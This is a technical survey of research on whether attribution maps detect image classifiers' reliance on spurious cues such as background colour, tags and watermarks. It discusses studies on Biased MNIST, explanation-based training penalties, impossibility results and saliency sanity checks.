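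### Measuring attribution where cues do not overlap

One way to deal with overlapping cues is to measure attribution on a dataset where the cues don't overlap. Barsbey and colleagues did this with Double MNIST when they studied how the learning rate (the size of each training step) affects reliance on spurious cues. Each image has two digits side by side. The left one determines the class, and the brighter right one is a shortcut that agrees with it in 97.5% of training images. Because the cues are in separate pixels, the share of IG attribution on the left digit is a sensible measure of how much the network uses the intended cue.

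They did not compute such shares for Colored MNIST because its colour and shape cues occupy the same pixels. Instead, they used a class-selectivity index, which measures how much more strongly a unit near the end of the network responds to the class that activates it most than to the others. On images where colour and digit are independent, a high value means that the unit responds to shape. On Double MNIST, the index and the IG shares changed similarly with the learning rate, which supports using the index where attribution shares are unavailable. However, the index measures what the network encodes, which may differ from what it uses.

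Barsbey and colleagues show IG maps for Colored MNIST to illustrate networks relying less on the spurious cue at high learning rates. Their accuracy figures are better evidence. With a ResNet18, a standard image network, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% depending on the learning rate. The maps add little, since a stroke can appear bright whether the network uses its colour or its shape.

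### Training with penalties on explanations

Another line of research uses explanations to change what a network learns. If penalising a certain kind of score makes a network stop using colour, the score probably captured something about its reliance on colour. Ross and colleagues introduced a training loss of this form:

loss = classification error + λ × (sum of squared gradients at the marked pixels) + a penalty on large weights.

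A person marks the pixels that should not matter, and training penalises the gradients of the summed log probabilities at those pixels, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. On Decoy MNIST, marking the patches restored the accuracy that the same network had reached on ordinary MNIST.

This approach has a weakness even when the cues are in separate places. A gradient penalty on blue pictures would barely affect the threshold classifier described earlier, because its gradient on those pictures is almost zero. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) therefore penalise the largest gradient they can find while varying the marked pixels around their original values. They report 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods across their experiments. This would work on the threshold classifier only if the search extended far enough from pure blue to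 reach the threshold.

When cues overlap, nobody can mark pixels that carry only the shortcut. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes two strategies for Decoy MNIST. One marks the patch and penalises attribution there, while the other marks the digit and rewards attribution there. On Colored MNIST, both strategies would mark the same stroke, because it carries both the colour and the shape.

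Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, addressed this by penalising single pixels instead of areas. They reasoned that one pixel of a coloured stroke can convey only colour, while a group of pixels can also convey shape. Their method, CDEP, uses contextual decomposition, which splits each logit into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and a remainder. During training, CDEP samples single pixels and pushes their separate contributions towards zero. The network can still use combinations of pixels.

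They tested this on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own stroke colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test set. They compared CDEP with two other penalties, one on squared gradients and one on expected gradients. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 30 runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CDEP | Squared gradients | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
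| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

All three penalties worked when the shortcut had its own location, but only CDEP helped when the shortcut was in the digit's stroke. With expected gradients, the network reached 10.0% only when the penalty was strong enough to make it give the same answer to every image, so this is not a useful improvement. Penalising differences between the scores of the three colour channels did not help either.

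This is evidence that the distinction between single pixels and groups captures something that pixel gradients miss. But 31.0% is far below the accuracy of an ordinary digit classifier. The distinction is also imperfect, since a single coloured pixel shows that the stroke passes through that position. A linear classifier can recognise most MNIST digits just by adding up contributions from single pixels, so the penalty discourages some uses of shape along with colour.

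Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, got a better result with a method based on location. A model trained on images and text outlines the digit, and an extra term in the loss rewards the classifier for concentrating its own map there. For ColorMNIST, they narrowed the outline to a thin band along the edge of the stroke to favour shape over colour. The classifier reached 64.9% on ColorMNIST and 96.2% on Decoy MNIST. A detector of flat colour would respond throughout the stroke, so confining the map to the edge probably favours detectors of boundaries. It can't exclude colour, because the edge is coloured too, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. (Their figures for CDEP and the squared-gradient penalty almost exactly match those of Rieger and colleagues, so they are probably not an independent replication.)

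Penalising the background also failed on COCO-on-Places, a dataset that resembles Biased MNIST more closely. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, trained networks on a version in which every training image showed an object cut from a photograph and placed on scenery matched to its class. Ordinary training gave 73.4% accuracy on images with the same pairings and 9.8% when the pairings changed. A squared-gradient penalty on the background gave 29.1% and 11.5%. Guessing among the nine classes would give 11.1%, so the penalty removed most of the network's accuracy on matching scenery without making it recognise objects on misleading scenery. Bassi and colleagues report that the penalties needed very large weights, which made training difficult. Networks may also need the background to find an object's outline, as in the suppressor example, but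 the experiment did not test this.

### Training on a teacher's explanations

Bassi and colleagues' own method trains one network, the student, to reproduce another network's attribution maps. In their main test on digits, the teacher had learned from MNIST digits in random colours, so it recognised shape. The student saw only images in which each digit had the stroke colour assigned to its class. It received a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer, and its training loss measured only the difference between the two networks' maps. Half the time the maps were computed for the teacher's highest logit, and otherwise for a randomly chosen other logit.

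They tried several kinds of map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a logit and works backwards through the network, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. The table gives percentage accuracy on the same handwritten digits in three sets of colours.

| What the student learned from | Training colours | Unseen colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
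| Labels | 100 | 16.9 | 0.2 |
| Teacher's outputs | 100 | 92.6 | 87.3 |
| Teacher's input gradients | 98.2 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| Teacher's gradients multiplied by the input | 98.7 | 97.4 | 94.4 |
| Teacher's LRP maps | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.3 |

These results don't contradict the argument that maps can't separate colour from shape when both are on the stroke, because the student matched the full maps, which have a separate score for each colour channel. The teacher's gradients for a red 3 include the effects of slightly lowering red and slightly raising green at every stroke pixel. If the teacher ignores colour, these effects add up to something close to zero. The student can therefore learn that colour doesn't matter without ever seeing a green 3. This information is in how the channel scores combine, not in which pixels are bright, so a heat map with one number per pixel discards it.

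The maps also account for only part of the students' success. A student that learned from the teacher's outputs did almost as well on swapped colours as one that learned from input gradients, though the two had different training settings. The student that learned from LRP maps had a clearer advantage. When Bassi and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the accuracy gap between training colours and swapped colours grew from 12.7 to 37.5 percentage points for the student that learned from outputs, but stayed at about 1 point for the LRP student. Even so, the LRP student had matched maps for several classes across 48,000 training images, which is far more information than a person gets from a single heat map of the digit 3.

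## What can stand in for a ground-truth attribution

A common way to test an attribution method is to plant a cue in the training images and check whether the maps highlight it. Researchers often call the planted cue the ground truth, but that phrase can refer to where the designer put the cue, which cue the trained network relies on, or the correct score for each pixel.

The designer of Biased MNIST knows where the colour is, and recolouring the images can show whether a trained network relies on it, but no known procedure determines the correct attribution score for each pixel.

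Confusing these stand-ins leads to mistakes. Every image shown to the network that Bahng and colleagues trained at ρ = 0.990 contained a planted colour cue, yet colour seems to have decided only about a tenth of the network's answers. A map that attributed little to the background might describe this network well, but it would fail a test based on where the designer put the cue.

### Why axioms do not fill the gap

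The axioms of integrated gradients (IG) are not enough to define the correct scores, because IG satisfies them for any baseline and its scores depend on the baseline.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. It concerns someone who sees only a network's attribution scores for one input and has to decide between two claims about how the network behaves when that input changes. The theorem has two main conditions. First, the attribution method must be complete and linear (in the sense described earlier for weighted sums of networks), as IG and SHAP are. Second, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, which roughly means that one can change a model's behaviour near the input and compensate for the change elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this second condition.

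Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. A rule that detects a behaviour with probability 0.9 in every network that has it will also give a false alarm about 90% of the time for some networks that don't. The theorem applies to identifying spurious features.

A small example shows how scores can leave the question of colour open. Let r, g and b be a picture's mean red, green and blue values. The linear colour classifier has the logit r − g − b. A patched version adds two terms:

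z = r − g − b + 2 max(0, g − r) + 2 max(0, b − r).

For a white digit of 150 pixels on pure red, both classifiers give a logit of 0.617. If we repaint the background green or blue, the linear classifier's logit falls to −1, while the patched classifier's stays at 0.617 because its extra terms exactly cancel the drop. Across these three backgrounds, only the linear classifier's logit depends on colour.

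Yet the two classifiers have identical maps for the red picture, both from IG with a black baseline and from gradient saliency. On the path from black to that picture, red always has the largest mean, so both extra terms and their derivatives are zero. The maps therefore cannot show which classifier responds to a change from red to green. Running both classifiers on the green picture does show this, and so does the total from IG with the green picture as its baseline, which is 1.617 for the linear classifier and 0 for the patched one.

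The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that maps of ordinary trained networks are usually uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues do, however, also report near-chance results on MNIST. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, but they also fail to distinguish the two classifiers in this example. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly on suitable inputs. Recolouring does this for colour.

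Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair, not that the scores add up to a known total. Caraker and colleagues describe ranking a collinear pair as a coin flip. The background pixels of Biased MNIST are an extreme case of collinearity because they all have the same colour. The paper's proposed remedy, averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models, may give a stable ranking, but the average would no longer describe one particular network.

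### Verifying reliance before testing the maps

Even without correct attribution scores, an experimenter can test whether maps distinguish networks that rely on a cue from networks that don't. This requires an independent test of reliance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used one that resembles recolouring. They took images that lacked the planted cue and that the network did not assign to the class associated with it. They then added the cue and measured the share of predictions that switched to that class, the spurious score. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tested.

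On Biased MNIST, this test would mean repainting backgrounds blue, the colour assigned to 3, and counting new predictions of 3. We can estimate the score by supposing that colour decides a fixed share q of images, as in the idealised mixture used earlier, and shape decides the rest without error. All the images decided by colour then switch to 3, and none of the others do. About a tenth of the images decided by shape already show a 3 and are left out, so the score is q / (q + 0.9(1 − q)). For the four networks that Bahng and colleagues trained, this gives about 1.00, 0.76, 0.32 and 0.12 as ρ falls from 0.999 to 0.990. Only the network at ρ = 0.999 would count as spurious, and none would clearly count as normal. Experiments that keep only the two extremes therefore leave out the harder case of networks that rely partly on a cue.

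### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted three cues in the images: a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, they added the tag to the images of one age group, so that a network could recognise that group by the tag alone.

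They then compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures visual likeness and equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their "ground truth" was a map highlighting only the planted cue. The table gives results for the tag, with gradient saliency before the slash and IG with a black baseline after it.

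| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.79 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| Normal and spurious networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.68 |
| Normal and spurious networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.39 |

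The first row shows moderate success at finding a cue when someone already suspects it and looks at tagged images. The second row makes this much less impressive, because normal networks did not rely on the tag but their maps still resembled the map of the tag alone. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the spurious network's, and IG barely distinguished the two networks. For bone age, IG did distinguish them, with a gap of 0.21.

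The last row represents a person who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue in this situation. The numbers alone don't establish this, because similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 are weak by their own scale, so the two networks' maps looked different. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ. But even a visible difference might not help, since a person with one network has no second map for comparison, and nothing in an untagged image points to a tag.

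Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag, but all the attribution methods did poorly at showing reliance on the background blur, even when the experimenters knew to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues also found attribution methods ineffective for non-visible artefacts in 2021. The background colour in Biased MNIST falls between these cases because it is as easy to see as the tag but covers a large area, like the blur.

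The ground-truth map in this experiment may also be wrong. A spurious score above 0.85 shows that adding the tag usually changes the answer, but not that the network uses the whole tag and nothing else. A network might recognise only the M. A map that highlighted just that letter would then be more accurate than the supposed ground truth, but might get a lower similarity score.

To confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the cue, for the class associated with it. For a suspected link between blue and 3, that means explaining z₃ on blue images. Their false-alarm results imply that the same maps should also be computed for a network known not to use the cue.

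### What people conclude from the maps

Similarity scores cannot measure what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant assessed dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend them for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and gave the others no warning.

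Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Others saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive the prediction of a class is to a concept the user names, such as a tag. A control group saw only predictions.

For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad, with or without a warning. TCAV lowered it to 3 without a warning and to 2 with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty networks.

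That conclusion is fair, although the maps may have made people more cautious. Even without a warning, participants with SmoothGrad gave normal networks a median rating of 4 and spurious ones a median of 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone deciding whether to deploy a network needs a clearer answer. The warning did not lower the median for SmoothGrad any further, which suggests that knowing a cue might exist was not enough to make the maps decisive.

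Kim and colleagues ran an earlier user study, in 2018, of whether attribution maps help people catch spurious correlations. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its answers on new images. This limitation is important here because knowing that a classifier relies on colour largely means being able to predict what it will do when the colour changes.

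### Information that people cannot see

If people can't find a cue in a set of maps, the maps may lack the information or people may be unable to read it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. Using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, they trained the classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 50%.

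Their criticism of the similarity measures is convincing. They made artificial heatmaps from pure noise, which carried no information about the network. The three SSIM measures that Adebayo and colleagues introduced still gave values between 0.965 and 0.996, close to those for ideal heatmaps. The second classifier's accuracy on the noise was 51%, which correctly showed that the noise contained nothing useful.

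They then tested real IG maps from networks that classify shapes. The images came from dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered scenes. The planted cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise added to every pixel. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy in per cent. "Unrelated images" lacked the cue and did not belong to the class associated with it.

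| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Noise | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

Cardozo and colleagues also made ideal heatmaps that highlighted the stripe, or its usual place, whenever the stripe was relevant and highlighted the shape otherwise. On unrelated images, the second classifier got only 49.2% with these ideal maps, because they were the same for both kinds of network. Real maps did better, so some of the information must lie outside the pattern a person would look for. They could see no obvious sign of it in the 3dshapes maps.

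This shows that IG maps can contain a lot of information about a network's training that people miss. It agrees with the experiment by Bassi and colleagues, in which a student network learned from another network's complete maps to ignore colour. It is weaker evidence that people can use maps to detect an unknown cue in practice. Nobody told the second classifier where to look, but it learned from correctly labelled maps of 140 networks, and someone has to choose a cue before training networks that rely on it. The second classifier may also have detected some other consistent difference between the two groups of networks, such as a side effect of their training data.

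The same procedure could be applied to Biased MNIST by training one group of networks at ρ = 0.999 and the other at ρ = 0.1. It would probably work, but the experimenter would need to recolour the images to confirm that each network belonged in its group. That recolouring test alone would show whether any new network uses colour or shape.

### Digits on biased background textures

An experiment much closer in design to Biased MNIST gave a more favourable result for one kind of map. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) placed MNIST digits on grey textures, one in the upper half of the image and another in the lower half. They linked one digit to a particular texture, which appeared at random in either half. In the strongly biased version, that texture appeared with every example of the digit and with no other digit. In the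 weakly biased version, it still appeared with every example of the digit, but sometimes with other digits too.

The networks performed segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole image. Hoyer and colleagues confirmed that the networks had learned the bias by testing them on images with independent textures, where the networks outlined the biased digit less accurately.

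Their method, grid saliency, first replaces everything outside the digit with a flat colour. It then searches for the smallest part of the original background that must be put back to return the network's confidence in the digit to its original level. If the digit alone is enough for that confidence, the map can be empty. They compared grid saliency with gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and a version of IG by measuring how much of each method's background attribution fell in the half with the linked texture.

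Grid saliency put more than 90% of its attribution on the linked texture, on both the strongly and the weakly biased datasets. The three gradient methods put close to 50% there, which is the chance level. When Hoyer and colleagues measured only the amount of attribution on the background, their version of integrated gradients (IG) did about as well as grid saliency for biased digits. But it also gave high values for digits without a linked texture, so telling the two kinds of digit apart would require a carefully chosen threshold.

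Two details affect how strongly this result counts against gradient methods. The version of IG tested averages the gradients from a black image to the input but doesn't multiply them by the change in each input value, so its scores don't satisfy completeness. The linked texture also changed position from image to image, and a network that looks for a texture in either half may be sensitive to both halves in every image. The result could therefore come from feature leakage, which Shah and colleagues later found in BlockMNIST, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it did.

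Grid saliency has the advantage of running the network on altered pictures, so it partly measures the effect of an intervention. It works better, though, when the cue has a definite location. In Biased MNIST, one patch of background might be enough to restore a colour-based prediction, and any other patch of the same size could work equally well. The method could then show that the network needs some background, but the choice of patch would be arbitrary. It could also highlight background that the network needs to recognise shape.

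### Comparing a biased network with a clean one

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, compared attribution maps from networks trained with and without a planted bias. In one dataset, they added a small, concentrated cue, a ball, to every photograph of a cat and to no photograph of a dog. In the other, the cue was a diffuse background. Apples always appeared in front of apple trees, while four other fruits appeared on varied backgrounds.

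They trained two standard networks, EfficientNet and MobileNet, on each dataset. Accuracy confirmed the bias. The biased EfficientNet, for instance, classified 99% of test images correctly when cats came with balls but only 74% when they did not. For the fruits, its accuracy fell from 97% to 77% when the backgrounds varied.

Schaaf and colleagues then measured the share of attribution that fell on each object, using IG, LRP and two methods based on activity in a late layer of the network, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. For images of cats with balls, the share on the cat was 0.7 to 0.9 in clean networks but 0.2 to 0.5 in biased ones. The share on the ball rose from at most about 0.1 to between 0.3 and 0.8. In the fruit task, EfficientNet's share on the apple fell by about 50 percentage points. The shares moved in the same direction with every attribution method, which is good evidence that the maps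 responded to the planted bias.

This result depends on the comparison with a clean network. If Schaaf and colleagues had looked only at the biased network, they would have had to decide what share of the attribution on an apple was normal. The earlier colour-only classifier shows why that is difficult. They used a black baseline for IG and combined the three colour channels by adding the squares of their scores. With those settings, 42% of the colour-only classifier's attribution would fall on a white digit that covers 19% of a red picture, although the classifier doesn't use shape at all.

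They also found a case where plausible maps were misleading. To check the maps, they replaced the highest-scoring 9 by 9 pixel regions with random values, one after another, and averaged the resulting fall in the network's performance. With IG and the biased EfficientNet, the average fall was 0.72 for cats but 0.00 for dogs. Replacing randomly chosen regions gave 0.04. The maps of dogs still looked plausible because they concentrated on the dog.

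Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the network relied almost entirely on the ball. If so, it could answer "dog" whenever it found no ball, and damaging the dog would not change that answer. A map can't highlight a missing ball, because it has no location. A planted cue can't fully explain the imbalance, since the clean EfficientNet had a smaller imbalance in the opposite direction (0.04 for cats and 0.18 for dogs). In either case, a map that highlighted the dog did not show that the network needed the dog. Schaaf and colleagues therefore advise against relying on visual inspection or a single measure.

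Their own use of this measure for the apples needs similar caution. With the biased EfficientNet, removing the regions that IG ranked highest gave an average fall of 0.01, compared with 0.13 for random regions. They take the low value to mean that the network used the large background, and conclude that the maps detected the diffuse bias. But a map that ranked the wrong regions highest would also get a low value. A cue that repeats across a large background can survive the removal of many small regions, so the measure can't distinguish a good map from a bad one here. The change in the apple's share of attribution is stronger evidence.

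### Faces, hair and a sensitive attribute

*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA has many more blond women than blond men, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut.

They used a segmentation model to outline the hair and the face, which they treated as the locations of the intended and spurious cues, respectively. They then kept the parts of each Grad-CAM map above a threshold of 0.7, chosen by looking at examples, and measured their overlap with each outline. For images that went against the usual pairing of hair colour and gender, the maps overlapped significantly more with the face.

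This is consistent with the classifier using gender, but the face is only a proxy for gender. Hair length and style can also reveal it, so a classifier could use gender while its map highlighted the hair. It could also use the face for something else, such as comparing hair colour with skin tone. The result is for Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from the last convolutional layer, and may not hold for gradient saliency or IG.

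Marani and colleagues then used the maps to look for biases without having to name the cue first. They kept only the highlighted parts of each image and passed them to existing tools that group a classifier's mistakes and describe each group in words. They report that this helped the tools find biases in CelebA and two other datasets. A map may therefore be useful for suggesting a cue to test separately, even if it can't prove that the network relies on that cue.

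### What the experimenters already knew

The favourable results cover cues of several kinds, but each depended on information that someone with a single unexamined network would not have.

| Study | Cues that maps revealed | Information used to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Tag and stripes, with many false alarms | The identity of the cue and images that contain it |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Square, stripe and noise | Labelled maps from networks with and without the bias |
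| Hoyer and colleagues | Background texture, located only by grid saliency | The outline of the digit and the half containing the texture |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Ball and apple-tree background | Outlines of the objects and a clean network for comparison |
| Marani and colleagues | Face region in a task about hair | Outlines of the hair and the face |

These experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and newer networks may give different figures. But a better network would not remove the need for outlines, labels or a clean network, because that need comes from how the researchers interpreted the maps.

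All this information is available for Biased MNIST. A researcher can outline every digit, train a clean network at ρ = 0.1 and check whether the background of the same images gets more attribution in the biased network. A large difference would be reasonable evidence that the bias had changed what the network does. It would not show how much of the change was due to colour, since a network that recognises shapes differently may also use the background differently.

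## Whether maps follow the trained model or the image

A map may highlight a structure only because of its image salience, meaning its brightness or sharp edges, regardless of what the network has learned. In Biased MNIST, the white digit is the brightest part of every picture and has the only edges. If maps follow image salience, they will show a digit whether the network uses shape, uses colour or has learned nothing.

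### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether maps depend on what a network has learned. The parameter test replaces the trained weights with random ones, from the last layer back to the first, and compares the maps of the same picture before and after. The label test trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original network's. The second network can only memorise its training images, so its accuracy on new images stays at chance. A map that barely changes in these tests can't explain what the original network learned.

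The tests used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, produced maps that hardly changed in the parameter test, even when every layer was random. Its combination with Grad-CAM failed in the same way.

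When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception, the IG map still showed the outline of a bird. The rank correlation between the old and new scores stayed high if they took absolute values first, but fell to about zero if they kept the signs. On MNIST, the network trained on shuffled labels also gave IG maps with a clear digit, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

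Edge detectors produce pictures similar to attribution maps without using a network, and Adebayo and colleagues show how an untrained network can act like an edge detector. Their example has a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU unit at every position and a sum over the whole picture. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a flat area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some units may be active and others not, so the derivatives can differ.

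In a Biased MNIST picture, this network would give the same derivative to every background pixel more than two pixels from the stroke, except at the picture's border. Strokes are usually a few pixels wide, so almost every stroke pixel is close to an edge. The gradient map of a random filter could therefore show the whole digit before any training.

### Signs, zeros and the input multiplier

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks. Two of the inventors of IG, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), had already argued in a reply, *A Note about*, that the similarity came largely from how the researchers had measured it.

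Nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and IG with a black baseline gives them a score of zero for every network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute scores fell sharply once the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. They also multiplied each digit image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the two products had a correlation of 0.42. The remaining similarity therefore came from the pixel values, which IG multiplies into both maps. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

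Coloured backgrounds would not remove this problem. In the earlier picture of a white digit on pure red, the background's green and blue values make up 54% of all input values and score zero for any network.

This reply is a stronger defence of the scores than of the heat maps usually made from them. Sundararajan and Taly note that the scores for parts of an 8 switched from positive to negative as the network was randomised, and that the total of the scores approached zero. A heat map of absolute values, rescaled to its brightest pixel, shows neither change. They also say they have not shown that IG is trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

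In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the multiplier by computing IG with and without it. On Inception, once three layers had been randomised, the map without the multiplier looked random, while the ordinary map still showed the structure of the picture. The map without the multiplier was about half as structurally similar to the original map as the ordinary one was. For MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels, removing the multiplier also removed almost all trace of the digit. They recommend computing both versions, which is sensible because the version without the multiplier no longer adds up to the difference between two logits.

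### A method that suppresses dark pixels

A multiplier can distort a map substantially, as it does in Rectified Gradients (RectGrad). To reduce noise, RectGrad passes a gradient back through a unit only if the gradient times the unit's activity exceeds a threshold. It then multiplies the result by the pixel values, and this last step produced the zero scores that Brocki and Chung found inside their black boxes.

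They found the same fault with photographs of faces. When they used RectGrad to explain the concept "eyeglasses" in a network that compresses and reconstructs faces, the map left dark sunglasses blank and highlighted the area around them. The sunglasses appeared in the map when they dropped the final multiplication. They suggest that such multiplication is also a simple reason why some maps change little under randomisation.

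Brocki and Chung consider the argument that multiplying by the pixel value gives a cleaner map when the target is bright. They reply that any knowledge of what the target looks like should go into the model. A white digit is a bright target. RectGrad would favour it over a coloured background for the same reason that it missed the sunglasses, and the map would look better without being more accurate.

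### What a randomisation test can establish

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can stay the same even when the method is not faulty. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network that forms a reasonable representation may well respond to the digit. A map that highlights the digit would then be right for both the trained and the untrained network. The same applies to shuffled labels, since a network that memorises MNIST images can tell them apart only by their strokes.

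To test this, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and neither map looked like an untrained network's. But the cues were separate objects, so the experiment does not show that a map could separate a digit from the colour around it.

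Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. The structural similarity index includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Pure noise has a covariance of about zero, so the index is close to zero and the noise gets an excellent result. The test therefore rewards noisy maps, and gradients are noisy.

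Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the top layers of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake in the background, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals past each block of layers, the logits were still clearly correlated with their old values after the researchers randomised a single layer. They also found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat gradients and IG in a test that covered up parts of the picture. Several of the researchers helped to develop LRP, but their argument about noise follows from the formula.

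*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) keeps the principle that a map should depend on the network's parameters and proposes two revised tests. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise, and the other avoids the disputed similarity measures.

None of these critics defends a method that ignores the network, and the tests are still useful for ruling one out. But passing them is weak evidence that a method's maps show what the network uses. Gradient saliency passes, yet its map for the colour-only network with one-pixel filters shows a clean silhouette of the digit. Choosing between colour and shape requires comparing trained networks that have learned to use a cue to different extents.

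### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues made this comparison with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a watermark, which was a pale, translucent logo with some text that covered about 12% of the picture. In the confounded setting, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class. In the third setting, no training image had it. For each setting, they trained a small convolutional network from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data.

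They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5. They explained every test photograph twice, once with the watermark and once without. Their measure of relative importance is the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 2 means those pixels scored twice the average. The last two columns give this measure for IG, averaged over cats and dogs.

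| Training images | AUROC, confounded test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, no watermarks | Relative importance, watermark present | Relative importance, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 1.04 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.38 | 1.19 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks used the watermark. The balanced networks did almost equally well on all three test sets, so the watermark must have had little overall effect on their classifications. Yet the watermark's pixels still scored 1.68 times the average in the balanced networks' maps. A Laplace filter, which detects edges without using a network, gave almost the same figure, 1.69.

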